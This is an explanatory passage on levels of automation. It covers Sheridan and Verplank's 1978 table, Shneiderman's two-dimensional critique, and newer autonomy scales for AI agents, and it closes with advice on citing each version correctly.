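In a Japanese introduction to the levels, Inagaki traces the idea to the 1978 report and adds that engineers of the time also used it to study the control of the Apollo lunar lander. They could not have used the 1978 table for that work, because the last Apollo landing was in December 1972, more than five years before the report. Inagaki may have had earlier discussions of automation in mind.

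### Shneiderman's objection

Shneiderman complains that a one-dimensional list sets automation against human control, a criticism that also applies to his own textbooks, which had repeated the idea. He believes SAE built the same unnecessary trade-off into its levels for cars. He also quotes a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which found levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development.

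On his two separate scales, a design can be high or low on each.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Digital camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for both high automation and high human control, especially in complex tasks that nobody understands well. But he accepts that an airbag has to deploy automatically because a person has no time to intervene, and that people play the piano because they want to do it themselves.

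Shneiderman also marks out a danger zone at each extreme. One is excessive human control, which lets people make deadly mistakes. The other is excessive automation, as in the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. He says its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots had no training in switching to manual control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also uses the framework to analyse failures, but it attributes the one-dimensional trade-off to the 2000 paper, not the 1978 report.

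The camera example only partly supports the objection. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a camera as using immense automation internally, for tasks such as measuring light and steadying the image, while the photographer keeps detailed and immediate control of the picture. But the automation and the control apply to separate decisions. The camera sets the exposure without the photographer's approval, and the photographer alone decides when to press the shutter. On the 1978 scale, the exposure might be at level 8 and the shutter at level 1.

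The trade-off is real within either decision. If the camera also chose when to take the picture, without asking, the photographer would have less control over the timing. The camera is a good counterexample to rating a whole device with one number, but not to Sheridan and Verplank's table, which covers only one decision. Shneiderman's two scales improve on the single number, but they have a similar weakness. "High" human control of a camera also summarizes many decisions, and a photographer who cares only about exposure might rate human control of the same camera as low.

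Shneiderman could answer that designers respond to the list as they see it, usually as ten lines without the limit stated in the title. This is a fair point about the scale's influence, but it supports printing the title with the levels at least as strongly as it supports abandoning them.

His claim that computer autonomy was a central goal of the 1978 levels is weaker. The MIT group was arguing for modest computer aid at the time, not full autonomy, and including full autonomy as the top level of a scale does not imply recommending it. He also reads the four stages as implying that full automation is the goal, but Parasuraman and colleagues argued for keeping people actively involved even where full automation would do better in theory.

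Shneiderman was also not the first to use two dimensions. Gawron describes a 1987 scheme in which Wiener rated cockpits by how much monitoring and how much controlling the computer did. Both of Wiener's scales measured the computer's share of the work, though, so Shneiderman's contribution was a separate scale for the human.

### The levels in work on AI agents

Since 2025, several groups have published levels for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. These groups tend to treat the 1978 scale as a predecessor and use something newer. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces graduated levels back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation and credits Parasuraman and colleagues with refining it. Both attributions are sound, though Hill and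 Bliss's levels are older. The framework rates agents on a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues instead of the ten-level scale.

That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines each level by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything the agent does. At level 2 the user and agent plan and carry out the work together, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, and at level 5 an observer who can only monitor.

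Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They hold the agent's abilities constant to show that the designer chooses how autonomous it is. Similarly, the computer at the pipe could find, choose and grip equally well at level 5 or level 8 of the 1978 table. Like Sheridan, they describe possible arrangements without recommending one. Unlike the 1978 table, their scheme allows the "user" to be another agent, so a machine might hold the veto.

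According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead adapted the SAE levels of driving automation. At level 1, a system can do a single automated task. At level 2 it can do a range of tasks, and at level 5 it can do all tasks without oversight. Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes the breadth of the work, which Miller called abstraction and kept separate from authority. Level 5 combines the two, so an agent that could do every task but needed approval for each one would have no obvious place on the scale.

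A ten-level list may also be a different scale from Sheridan and Verplank's. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) cites ten "Levels of Robot Autonomy" that run from manual control, through levels such as batch processing and decision support, to full automation. "Supervisory control" is the ninth of these. The MIT group used the term for the whole arrangement, whichever of their ten levels applied to a given decision.

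The number 5 is now especially easy to misread. In the 1978 table and the 2000 list, it means the computer must wait for approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means the user can only watch, and on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, it means nobody oversees the system. An engineer who read "no agent may exceed level 5" using the wrong scale could remove the approval that the rule was meant to protect.

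### Citing each version

Readers can identify most versions by a few phrases. "Plenty of time to stop it" comes from 1978, while "a restricted time to veto" and "ignoring the human" come from the later wording. A list of eight levels is neither the 1978 table nor the 2000 list.

- **The 1978 table:** Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, MIT Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, report number ADA057655. A writer who quotes only the ten descriptions should mention the other two columns and include the restriction to a single step.
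- **The 1992 book:** Sheridan (1992), *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, MIT Press. The quotation should come from the book itself, because the 2000 list may not match it word for word.
- **The 2000 list:** Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, Part A, volume 30, number 3, pages 286–297. The list is on page 287. To credit the original idea as well, a writer can add "after Sheridan and Verplank (1978)".
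- **The revised list:** PetroWiki, *Levels of automation*, with the word "revised". PetroWiki does not name the person who revised it, so the eight levels should not go under Sheridan and Verplank's names alone.
- **A paraphrase:** the person or organization that wrote it. For the ten levels on the workshop slides, that is The Aerospace Corporation, even though the heading on the slide names Sheridan and Verplank.
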